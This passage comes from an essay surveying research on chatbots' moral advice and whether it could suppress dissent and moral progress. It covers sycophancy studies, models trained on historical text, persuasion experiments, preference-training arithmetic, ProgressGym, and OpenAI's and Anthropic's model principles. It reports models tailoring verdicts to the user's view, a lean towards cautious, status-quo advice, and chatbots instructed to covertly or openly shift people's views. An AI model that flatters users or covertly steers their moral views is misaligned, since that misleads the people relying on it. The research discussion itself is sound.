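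Developers may not have chosen all the values their models express. Honesty and avoiding harm are deliberate aims, and Kirgis suggests that training for honesty might explain why models give loyalty so little weight, since the two often conflict. But it seems unlikely that anyone at Meta wanted a model whose advice would change when a user swapped "approve" for "oppose". Raters may have preferred cautious answers in individual cases without noticing that their choices added up to a preference for leaving things alone.

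Van Nuenen also asked the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would. This closed 38 per cent of the gap between models and commenters in how often they recommended leaving, but it made the models even more likely to offer sympathy instead of permission to act. DeepSeek became as blunt as the commenters, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. So at least some of the caution is a default that users can change if they think to, and that developers could presumably change for everyone.

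### Whoever is asking

A sycophantic chatbot favours the views of whoever is talking to it. Tennant and colleagues simulated conversations with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and found that both the models' verdicts and their justifications shifted modestly towards the user's stated view. A user who read the reasons carefully might therefore not notice that they had been tailored to her view. Spreading the same considerations over several messages, instead of giving them all at once, changed the verdict in 10 to 24 per cent of cases.

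Another test found a much higher rate of agreement with the user, though in a much smaller model. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used everyday advice posts to test whether a model would side with the narrator whichever party to a conflict was telling the story. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 did so 45.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tried to improve the model's moral judgement by rewarding it for good arguments. The model wrote competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, judged which were better, and learned from the results. Afterwards it hedged less, and reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of difficult cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But it did not become more independent of the person asking. It still sided with both narrators 44.0 per cent of the time, and it accepted the user's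 framing of a problem in 7.5 per cent of posts, up from 5.2 per cent.

Showing the model four carefully chosen examples worked better, cutting the sycophancy rate to 26.8 per cent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of posts.

A sycophantic adviser would have encouraged both Lay and the slaveholders. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who consult an adviser accept slavery and 5 reject it. An adviser that always sided with the majority would press the 5 to change their minds. A perfectly sycophantic adviser would encourage all 100, so the dissenters would keep their view but the other 95 would get no reason to reconsider theirs. The dissenters would also discover how weak some of their arguments were only when they met a hostile neighbour. Undecided people give a sycophantic adviser little to agree with, so they are more exposed to its other biases, including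 any preference for the status quo.

All these studies measured the advice, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could test the Philadelphia example more directly by training a model only on text written before a certain date, then asking it about a practice that people later condemned. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces one such model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others in English, including GPT-1900, Talkie-1930, and TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text ends in 1875.

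None of these models has a cutoff early enough to stand in for the shopkeeper's adviser. Britain and the United States had both abolished slavery by 1875, so a model that condemned it would only be repeating the settled opinion of its day. Women's suffrage is a better subject for the models that stop at 1900 or 1913, because British women still couldn't vote in parliamentary elections and newspapers covered the question widely. But suffrage already had a mass movement behind it by 1913, so this would test how a model handles an open controversy, not whether it can depart from a near-consensus.

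Limited evidence suggests that models of this kind absorb the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Both continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a population study and made up the statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

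*Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. These results fit the first part of the Philadelphia story, in which an adviser picks up the assumptions of its library. They don't show what such an adviser would tell someone who doubted those assumptions. The Polish models were continuing a piece of text, and a phrase like "the Jewish question" tends to prompt the kind of column that used to appear under it.

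A historical model is difficult to use for advice because it first needs training in how to hold a conversation, and examples from modern people or chatbots can introduce modern attitudes. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of the Llama models suggests that this training can change moral answers a good deal. It is easier to ask a current model to answer as someone from the past would, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing. Of the methods tested, only training from scratch on period text guaranteed that nothing from later decades got in.

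Foot-binding might make a better test than slavery. A few Chinese writers had criticised it before 1840, but most families of any standing still practised it, much like slavery in the shopkeeper's Philadelphia. Researchers could repeatedly give Lüshi-1840 three versions of the question: one from a mother who simply asks what to do about her daughter's feet, one from a mother who admits that the child's pain troubles her, and one from a mother who asks for the strongest case against the custom. If the model produced a defence of foot-binding for the first mother and a strong case against it for the third, the criticism would have been available, but only to someone who already knew to ask for it.

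## Whether people adopt AI's moral judgements and become more alike

Biased advice affects moral reform only if people take it. Several recent experiments have tested how people respond to a chatbot's moral verdicts, and two large studies have examined records of real conversations. People often change their answers, but the evidence that they become more alike is weaker. None of these studies measured whether fewer people dissent.

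### How far moral judgements move, and for how long

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, lowering those above the midpoint of 5 and raising those below it, and four with another chatbot that kept to non-moral matters.

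Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of acts they had first rated above 5 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had also rated acts below 5, the average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the acts they had discussed with the other chatbot barely changed. The immediate effects had a Cohen's d of 0.74 to 1.58. This measure divides a change by the typical spread of people's scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change after the conversation wasn't statistically significant. People's views on how severely to punish the acts showed no consistent lasting change.

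Someone who gives an extreme rating tends to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Since the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle, this could explain some of the change. The comparison acts can't rule it out, because their average started near the middle, where falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot even when they know it is trying to persuade them.

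In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (a deontological outlook) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (a utilitarian one). In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed all 20 with one of the two versions a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that.

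The researchers scored people's attachment to rules and to consequences separately, so a person could score high on both. They compared dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good than harm with dilemmas in which it doesn't. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 50 per cent of the first kind and 90 per cent of the second. Her score for consequences is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her score for rules is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

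Each version raised the score that matched its outlook and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The dilemmas were the same each time, so people may partly have been remembering their earlier answers. In a second experiment, however, the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which memory alone wouldn't explain.

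The participants in the first experiment each had about 49 exchanges with a chatbot about moral dilemmas, far more than most people would choose to have in one go. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied influence during ordinary use over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally over eight weeks. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

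Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger, because outside such experiments users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

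This is reassuring about people who never raise a moral question, because a chatbot biased towards existing practices would rarely get the chance to defend one that hardly anyone questions. But the argument about AI and moral progress is mainly about people who already have doubts and do raise the subject. The Philadelphia shopkeeper who asks whether slavery is wrong is one of them, so her case is more like the open condition than the covert one, except that an ordinary chatbot isn't usually trying to change her mind.

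When AI does try to persuade people, it can be very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters, mostly because it could supply more information faster. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, replies that there is no evidence of such power outside studies, even though every political campaign could use it. That is a fair point about campaigns, but persuasion through moral advice that people ask for in private would be much harder to detect.

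### Deference or reasons

People who changed their answers in these experiments may have been deferring to the chatbot or weighing its arguments. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to tell the two apart in three studies of British adults, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

The first study gave 189 people six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable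 than the AI but followed both about equally.

In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after seeing its advice. During the tryout, AdviceAI gave sensible advice to half of them and ridiculous advice to the rest, recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project. The quality of this earlier advice had no significant effect on how far AdviceAI's moral advice moved people. By the paper's estimates, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards selfishness in both groups. Unselfish advice had a smaller effect.

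People might have ignored the chatbot's record because they were judging its reasons. The third study, with 663 people, tested this by varying the reasons. All participants got selfish advice from an AdviceAI that had been sensible until then. One group read the original arguments. Another read a recommendation without arguments, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third read absurd arguments, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

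The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and good arguments did not move them significantly further. Absurd arguments moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. They note that Krügel and colleagues independently found something similar, in that adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone.

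There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, judging from the published averages, good arguments moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The study was planned to detect a difference of around 9, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from good arguments. Second, everyone already knows why a person might prefer $300 to $200, and the restated dilemma mentioned both prices. The bare recommendation may have prompted people to weigh that reason again, in which case they were still reasoning. An unfamiliar problem would be a better test, because people couldn't supply the arguments themselves.

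If the researchers are right, though, this is a problem for those who want chatbots to give users reasons they can assess, because users might register only which option a chatbot favoured, however good its explanation. They might also not realise they were doing this. Most participants in the third study said the AI had not affected their answers. Those who read good arguments said they had rethought more than those who read none, but their answers had not moved significantly further. Surveys that ask people whether they think for themselves are therefore weak evidence of whether they do.

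*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite side. Some participants believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more likely to come round to its view. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

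In the study with the imaginary philosopher, by contrast, the label made no difference, perhaps because people only read the advice and could not answer it. Tomaino's result matters more for Wark's view that people reason well when they have to answer an opponent. An AI may be a poor substitute for a human opponent if people don't bother to answer it, though exercise times are not much of a moral issue and people might argue harder about abortion.

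*People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026) reports that in studies led by Zheng, more religious people were more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities and asked them for moral guidance more often, even after the researchers allowed for how much moral advice people sought from any source. DeSteno says the reason is unclear. If the pattern holds up, it could matter for reform, because Lay, Woolman and Benezet were all devout. But they spent years defying or lobbying their own religious authorities, and the average believer in a survey may not be much like them.

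### Moral verdicts in ordinary conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the dilemma and show people the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what users do when nobody is directing them. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, which other copies of Claude classified so that no researcher had to read private messages.

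Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") | about 1 in 210 |
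| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | about 1 in 2,100 |

In most of the mild cases, people consult the AI without deferring to it. Moderate and severe cases together make up about one conversation in 190. That is rare, but at the same rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a hypothetical suggested by Sharma and colleagues, would have roughly half a million moderate or severe cases daily, including about 48,000 severe ones. The severe figure is less certain. When the researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

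In the moderate and severe conversations, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. Claude most often judged someone's character, typically that of a person in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". These conversations tended to stay at the same level of dependence. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. They also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, since the kind of person who leaves a rating may also have changed.

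These results fit the experiments in which people accepted advice without much resistance, but they don't establish that anyone's values changed. The researchers looked for signs that a user had adopted a judgement at odds with her own values, and found none. They did find some users who had acted on false beliefs or regretted sending a message Claude had written. As they point out, their method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would therefore miss a user who had fully absorbed another's values.

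The study also treats a judgement as distorted if it departs from the user's own values, which is not the standard that matters for moral progress. By the study's standard, a planter who freed his slaves only because an AI told him to, against everything he believed, would be a victim of distortion, but a planter who sincerely approved of slavery would not be if the AI left his view unchanged. And most of the verdicts were about partners, relatives and colleagues, with users asking whether someone had broken a rule that nearly everyone accepts. Such questions occasionally lead to reform, as they did for the women in Ithaca who named sexual harassment, but those women were discussing their experiences with each other rather than with an AI.

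### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

People who consult the same few chatbots might drift towards the same views. Qiu and colleagues, whose model of lock-in predicts this, looked for signs of it in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on one website over about a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts from what users wrote, and arranged them in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow concepts. Their main tests used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

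Their measure of diversity depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a category containing two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, a set of messages whose concepts all fell within a single cluster of a thousand, but were otherwise unrelated, would score 0.5.

Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of tasks to different models, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the difference. They also suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because users learn to use a versatile tool better.

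The evidence is more consistent around the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. An outside trend would probably change what people wrote about gradually, so a sudden bend in the diversity curve on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. The researchers could test three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo, and on their main measure the curve bent downwards each time. But three alternative measures did not confirm the result for the later GPT-3.5-turbo switch. Two showed falls too small to distinguish from chance, and the third showed a rise that narrowly missed statistical significance.

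The population of users could also have changed. To check, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them. Diversity still fell on all six measures after new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure was not. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why diversity fell.

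A larger problem for the argument about moral progress is that the measure tracks which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. Two users who write about abortion from opposite sides would look much alike, while a group of people who all approved of slavery would look diverse if they wrote to the chatbot about different subjects. The models are also several generations old. WildChat gives some reason to suspect that new versions narrow the range of subjects people bring to a chatbot, but very little information about whether their moral opinions are converging.

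### From changed minds to fewer dissenters

A chatbot can persuade individuals without making a population more alike. If it made everyone judge a practice 7 points more harshly on a 100-point scale, people would disagree exactly as much as before. The effect on the spread of opinion depends on which people the chatbot pushes in which direction. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which would make opinions more alike if it did the same to a whole population. A sycophantic chatbot that encouraged each user's existing view could move opinions further apart. Current models lean towards caution on some questions and towards the user's view on others, so we can't predict the overall effect from the experiments with instructed chatbots.

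Convergence doesn't show a loss of dissent either. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 reject a practice. If the other 980 all come to defend it in the same words because they have asked the same chatbot, opinion has become more uniform, but there are still 20 dissenters. Dissent could also fall with little change in average opinion. If the chatbot talks ten of the dissenters out of their view, and each one's rating of how wrong the practice is falls from 80 to 20, the town's average falls by only 0.6 points. A study of average opinion would probably not detect the loss of half the dissenters.

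For the same reason, the small effect of covert persuasion in the study by Velez and colleagues is less comforting than it looks. A shift of one percentage point matters little in an evenly split population, but it could halve a minority of 2 per cent.

A study that could detect such a loss would have to look for it directly, and would need to be large. With 53 participants, one would expect about one person from a 2 per cent minority. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a minority had fallen from 2 to 1 per cent, a simple experiment would need about 2,300 people in each of two groups. It could work like this:

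1. Recruit whole communities, such as workplaces, student residences and congregations, because dissent spreads between people who know each other. Assigning communities to conditions, instead of individuals, would require still more participants.
2. Ask everyone beforehand which widely accepted practices they think are wrong, and why. The questions should be open, since a list drawn up by researchers would leave out the practices nobody has thought to question.
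3. Give some communities an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to persuade. Give others the same chatbot, altered so that it helps with everything except moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside the AI companies could alter a chatbot's answers with a browser extension.
4. Continue for at least a year, and record whether people in the second condition take their moral questions to friends, to other chatbots or to nobody.
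5. Ask the opening questions again, along with some about a new practice that few people have considered. Record what people think privately, how they got there, and whether they have objected to anyone aloud.

The last step matters because different kinds of loss call for different responses. If the communities with moral advice had as many private doubters as the other communities but fewer open objectors, the chatbot would have reduced dissent without reducing independent reasoning. If there were also fewer doubters, the chatbot would have affected the reasoning itself. More doubters and more objectors would support the view that AI can widen moral exploration. If both numbers stayed the same but people's reasons grew more alike, people might be losing variety in their arguments before losing it in their conclusions.

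Even this study couldn't show whether the missing dissenters had been right. A laboratory version could avoid this problem by having groups adopt a rule that the researchers knew was bad. The rule would earn the groups' members money but secretly cost a second set of participants more than it earned them. A few members would get a glimpse of the harm, and some groups could consult an AI that had learned only from what their own members had written so far. The researchers could then count how many of the members who had seen the harm spoke up about it, with and without the AI.

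## Aligning AI to values that are still changing

Developers have to decide how a chatbot should treat unpopular moral views before anyone has run an experiment like this. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to act according to what people want or value, would be easier if those values stayed the same. In 1780 Pennsylvania passed a law to gradually abolish slavery, so an adviser aligned to respectable opinion there in 1730 would have been out of date within a lifetime. Training on the opinions of 1730 could also have almost entirely removed the antislavery view that later won.

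### How preference training shrinks a minority

Suppose that 100 Philadelphians compare two answers to the question "May I keep a slave if I treat him well?" Answer A is yes, answer B is no, and 97 of the 100 prefer A. To train a model on these choices, a developer would usually start with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that people's preferences depend only on the gap between the scores:

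Chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

If the two rewards are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50 per cent. Training then has four steps.

1. The developer finds the rewards that best fit the raters' choices. Under the formula, the odds of preferring A are e^d. The actual odds were 97 to 3, so d = ln(97/3), or about 3.48.
2. The developer adjusts the model to earn as much reward as possible. With no other constraint, the model would end up giving answer A every time, because A always earns more.
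3. To prevent such extremes, the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty is a chosen weight, here 0.5, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model started out giving A and B equally often.
4. The best compromise is the point where giving A slightly more often would add as much penalty as reward. There, the logarithm of the odds of A over B equals d divided by the weight. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the logarithm, which squares the odds, from 97/3 to (97/3)², or about 1,045 to 1. The model therefore gives answer B about 0.1 per cent of the time.

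If 1,000 people asked this model the question, about one would hear that keeping a slave is wrong, compared with 30 if the answers had matched the raters' opinions.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty weight. A weight of 1 would have reproduced the raters' 3 per cent exactly, while smaller weights, which are common in published experiments, exaggerate the majority's share even more. The table shows how often the model would give a new moral answer as support for it grew among the raters, again starting from even odds.

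| Raters who prefer the new answer | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weight of 0.1, the model hardly ever gives the new answer until nearly half of the raters prefer it, and then it switches quickly. It behaves much like the AI in Le's model that always states the majority view, and that AI could preserve an old error indefinitely.

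The formula also assumes that all raters share a single scale for judging answers, so it treats the three people who prefer B as having misread that scale, not as having a different moral view. The rewards don't depend on what raters know or how strongly they feel. They would be the same even if those three were the only raters who had ever been enslaved.

Real training is less simple than this. Developers often stop before the model reaches the best compromise, and a model learns its rewards from many questions at once. Raters might also prefer an answer that sets out both views to a plain yes or no. Training would then make that answer more common, and nearly everyone who asked would see the case against slavery. So the outcome depends a good deal on whether raters like answers that include the opposing view.

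Raising the weight to 1 would be a poor solution because each person would get a yes or a no at random. It would also weaken the training that discourages dangerous or useless answers.

### Training on the history of moral change

Researchers could teach a model how opinions change, instead of adjusting how it learns from today's opinions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and other text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 further on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers then used 5,104 questions to score each model's morals on 19 scales, such as how much weight it gives to fairness or loyalty.

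The researchers set three challenges for alignment methods. In the first, an AI learns from the preferences of one century's stand-in after another and has to keep up as they change. In the second, it gets the same information but scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI also influences the stand-in, because the researchers train the stand-in on the AI's answers. They then compare the resulting values with those of the real centuries that followed.

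Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. One retrains the AI on each new century's preferences, and the other forecasts the next preferences from the trend and trains the AI on those. As a simplified example, if support for an answer had risen from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, the second method would train the AI on 40 per cent.

Forecasting had mixed results. On the second challenge, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a separate model to predict rewards, the best forecasting method scored 29.5 and the best following method 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, following scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. On the third challenge, forecasting combined with reinforcement learning damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins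 reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

A more basic objection is that the scoring treats later values as better. Between 1880 and 1910, support for eugenics was growing among educated people in several countries. A forecasting method applied to those decades might have trained an AI to recommend compulsory sterilisation before most of the public supported it. ProgressGym works in steps of a century, which would smooth out some temporary trends like this, but the trend reversed too late to help the people whom Indiana sterilised after 1907.

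Forecasts can also only extend ideas already in the data. Qiu and colleagues concede that a method based on data may just amplify existing moral concepts, and that it is unclear how new ones would emerge. For example, the women in Ithaca named sexual harassment in 1975. A model could have tracked attitudes to honesty, loyalty and women's work up to 1974 without containing the idea that what these women had experienced was a single kind of wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI could instead assist with moral philosophy, where new concepts might come from reasoning. That would avoid the limits of trend data, but it would again be unclear how anyone could tell whether a new concept was an improvement.

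Tianyi Qiu, who led ProgressGym, later led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which looked for the third challenge's feedback loop in real ChatGPT conversations and found only preliminary evidence. Other researchers have built historical models, such as TypewriterLM, from scratch. This avoids a flaw in ProgressGym's stand-ins, which were built from Llama 3 and so had been trained on modern writing before any medieval text. Better stand-ins would make the challenges more realistic, but they wouldn't show which changes in values were progress.

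### Living with disagreement

Some researchers doubt that people's values will converge. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias. They find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had matured further together.

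Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but were writing in a personal capacity, think the axiom is optional and probably false. They point to disagreements that persist however much education, information and time people have. They think a diverse society is held together by practical arrangements for managing conflict, such as courts, elections and habits of compromise. So instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" They think an AI should suit its behaviour to its setting, let communities customise it, keep adapting as norms change, and answer to several centres of authority instead of one.

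Letting communities have different AIs has a clear advantage for moral exploration. Like the separate groups in Hedden and Raghavan's model, they are less likely to all make the same mistake, and people can see how another community lives. One AI serving both Pennsylvania, where antislavery Quakers prevailed, and Barbados, where they didn't, might have learned mostly from the planters.

But customising an AI for a community means deciding who speaks for the community. In 1738 the Quaker overseers would have claimed that right, and would be unlikely to have chosen an adviser that encouraged Benjamin Lay. An arrangement can also keep the peace among the people it recognises while oppressing the rest. Virginia's courts and legislature, for example, settled disputes between planters reasonably well, but enslaved people had no say in either institution.

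Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say pluralism often depends on widely held rules, including condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, and that people can defend these rules on practical grounds without calling them timeless truths. But the widely held rules of 1730 wouldn't have condemned slavery. The paper also cites the federal enforcement of school desegregation as an example of people obeying a law they disliked. This explains how a reform can last without everyone's agreement, but not why desegregation was better than segregation.

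Dissent is just as important in a society that never reaches a final agreement. Such a society can still treat people better or worse, and someone has to object when it treats them badly.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more concerned with who has the right to decide what an AI tells people. According to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a summary by their research group, MINT, they examine three leading ways of giving an AI its values: collecting the public's views, training on raters' preferences, and writing a constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or makes the answer politically legitimate.

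A chatbot asked whether assisted suicide is wrong could be trained to follow a survey, the judgments of hired raters or a constitution written by its developer. If 60 per cent of survey respondents said it wasn't wrong, that wouldn't prove the other 40 per cent mistaken, and the respondents would never have agreed to let the survey settle the matter. Hired raters are a smaller and less representative group. A company that writes a constitution can explain its reasons, but users didn't elect the company.

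Developers already combine these methods. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank answers and compared their rankings with those of a language model told to apply the company's written principles. The rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI points out that a statement such as "the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support different rankings, depending on which model interprets it. Agreement with the public is also little help to a dissenter, because it shows only that most people find the principles acceptable, as most Philadelphians found slavery in 1730.

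The best reply to Schuster and Kilov is that a chatbot has to do something when people ask it moral questions. Refusing to answer leaves people with their neighbours' opinions, and listing both sides requires deciding which sides to list. Newspapers and teachers make similar choices without anyone voting on them, and we don't usually think they should keep quiet. But a reader can change newspapers more easily than a society can escape the influence of a few chatbots, so it seems fair to ask more of the companies that make them.

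Their argument also applies only to reasonable disagreement, and societies often fail to recognise when a disagreement is reasonable. Most leading Quakers in 1738 thought Lay was a nuisance. A developer could follow every rule for handling reasonable disagreement and still leave out his views.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI calls its written principles the Model Spec. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

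According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants its model to be objective on contested questions but lets it take a side when a user asks. OpenAI also doesn't want the model to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides what a user really wants, or "what future society should choose", because it would be substituting its own judgement for people's. OpenAI would still let the model consider what a user would think after learning more or reflecting longer. If someone is about to send an angry email that she might regret, the model can raise that possibility and help her think, but it shouldn't act as if she had already made the decision it expects her to reach.

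This rules out the most ambitious use of ProgressGym, which is to build an AI that forecasts the next century's morals and acts on them now. But a more modest AI could still respond to the Philadelphia shopkeeper, if she said that slavery troubled her, by prompting her to consider what an enslaved man might say about it and leaving the conclusion to her.

Parts of the new Spec could work against dissenters. Under "care", OpenAI wants the model to follow relevant social and professional norms, which in the 1730s permitted slavery. Users can change many of these defaults, but they are unlikely to try if they don't know that a norm is open to question. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He regrets that OpenAI dropped a section telling the model to be curious, which the company had classed as style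 guidance.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin reports.

The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies less on rules and more on character and judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, such as abortion, though it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

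The constitution treats ethics as a subject still under investigation, and Anthropic expects human moral traditions to keep developing. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should strongly prefer to act in conventional ways. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, such as opposition to exploitation and abuse, it should suspect the reasoning has gone wrong.

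This last test could have helped or hindered an abolitionist, depending on how Claude applied it. Most Philadelphians would have said they opposed exploitation, so an adviser that took that principle seriously could have condemned slavery without failing the test. An adviser that went by what respectable people did would have concluded that the abolitionist's reasoning had gone wrong. Mary Wollstonecraft would have done well under the first approach because she extended a principle her circle already accepted, but a reformer with a new principle would do badly under both.

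Both companies also rely on balanced answers, which help only once a question is contested. A user who asks about a practice that hardly anyone disputes will get the accepted view, because it looks like plain fact. Chatbots already tend to favour existing policies in some kinds of advice, and a rule about balance would not correct this for a practice that nobody thinks to question. A company could train its model to mention serious objections to uncontested practices, but it would then have to decide which objections were serious.

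### Telling reform from harm

An AI that gave dissenters more of a hearing would give it to eugenicists as well as abolitionists. As in the earlier example of 1,000 moral ideas, extra dissent can lead a society to adopt more bad reforms than good ones if it is poor at filtering them.

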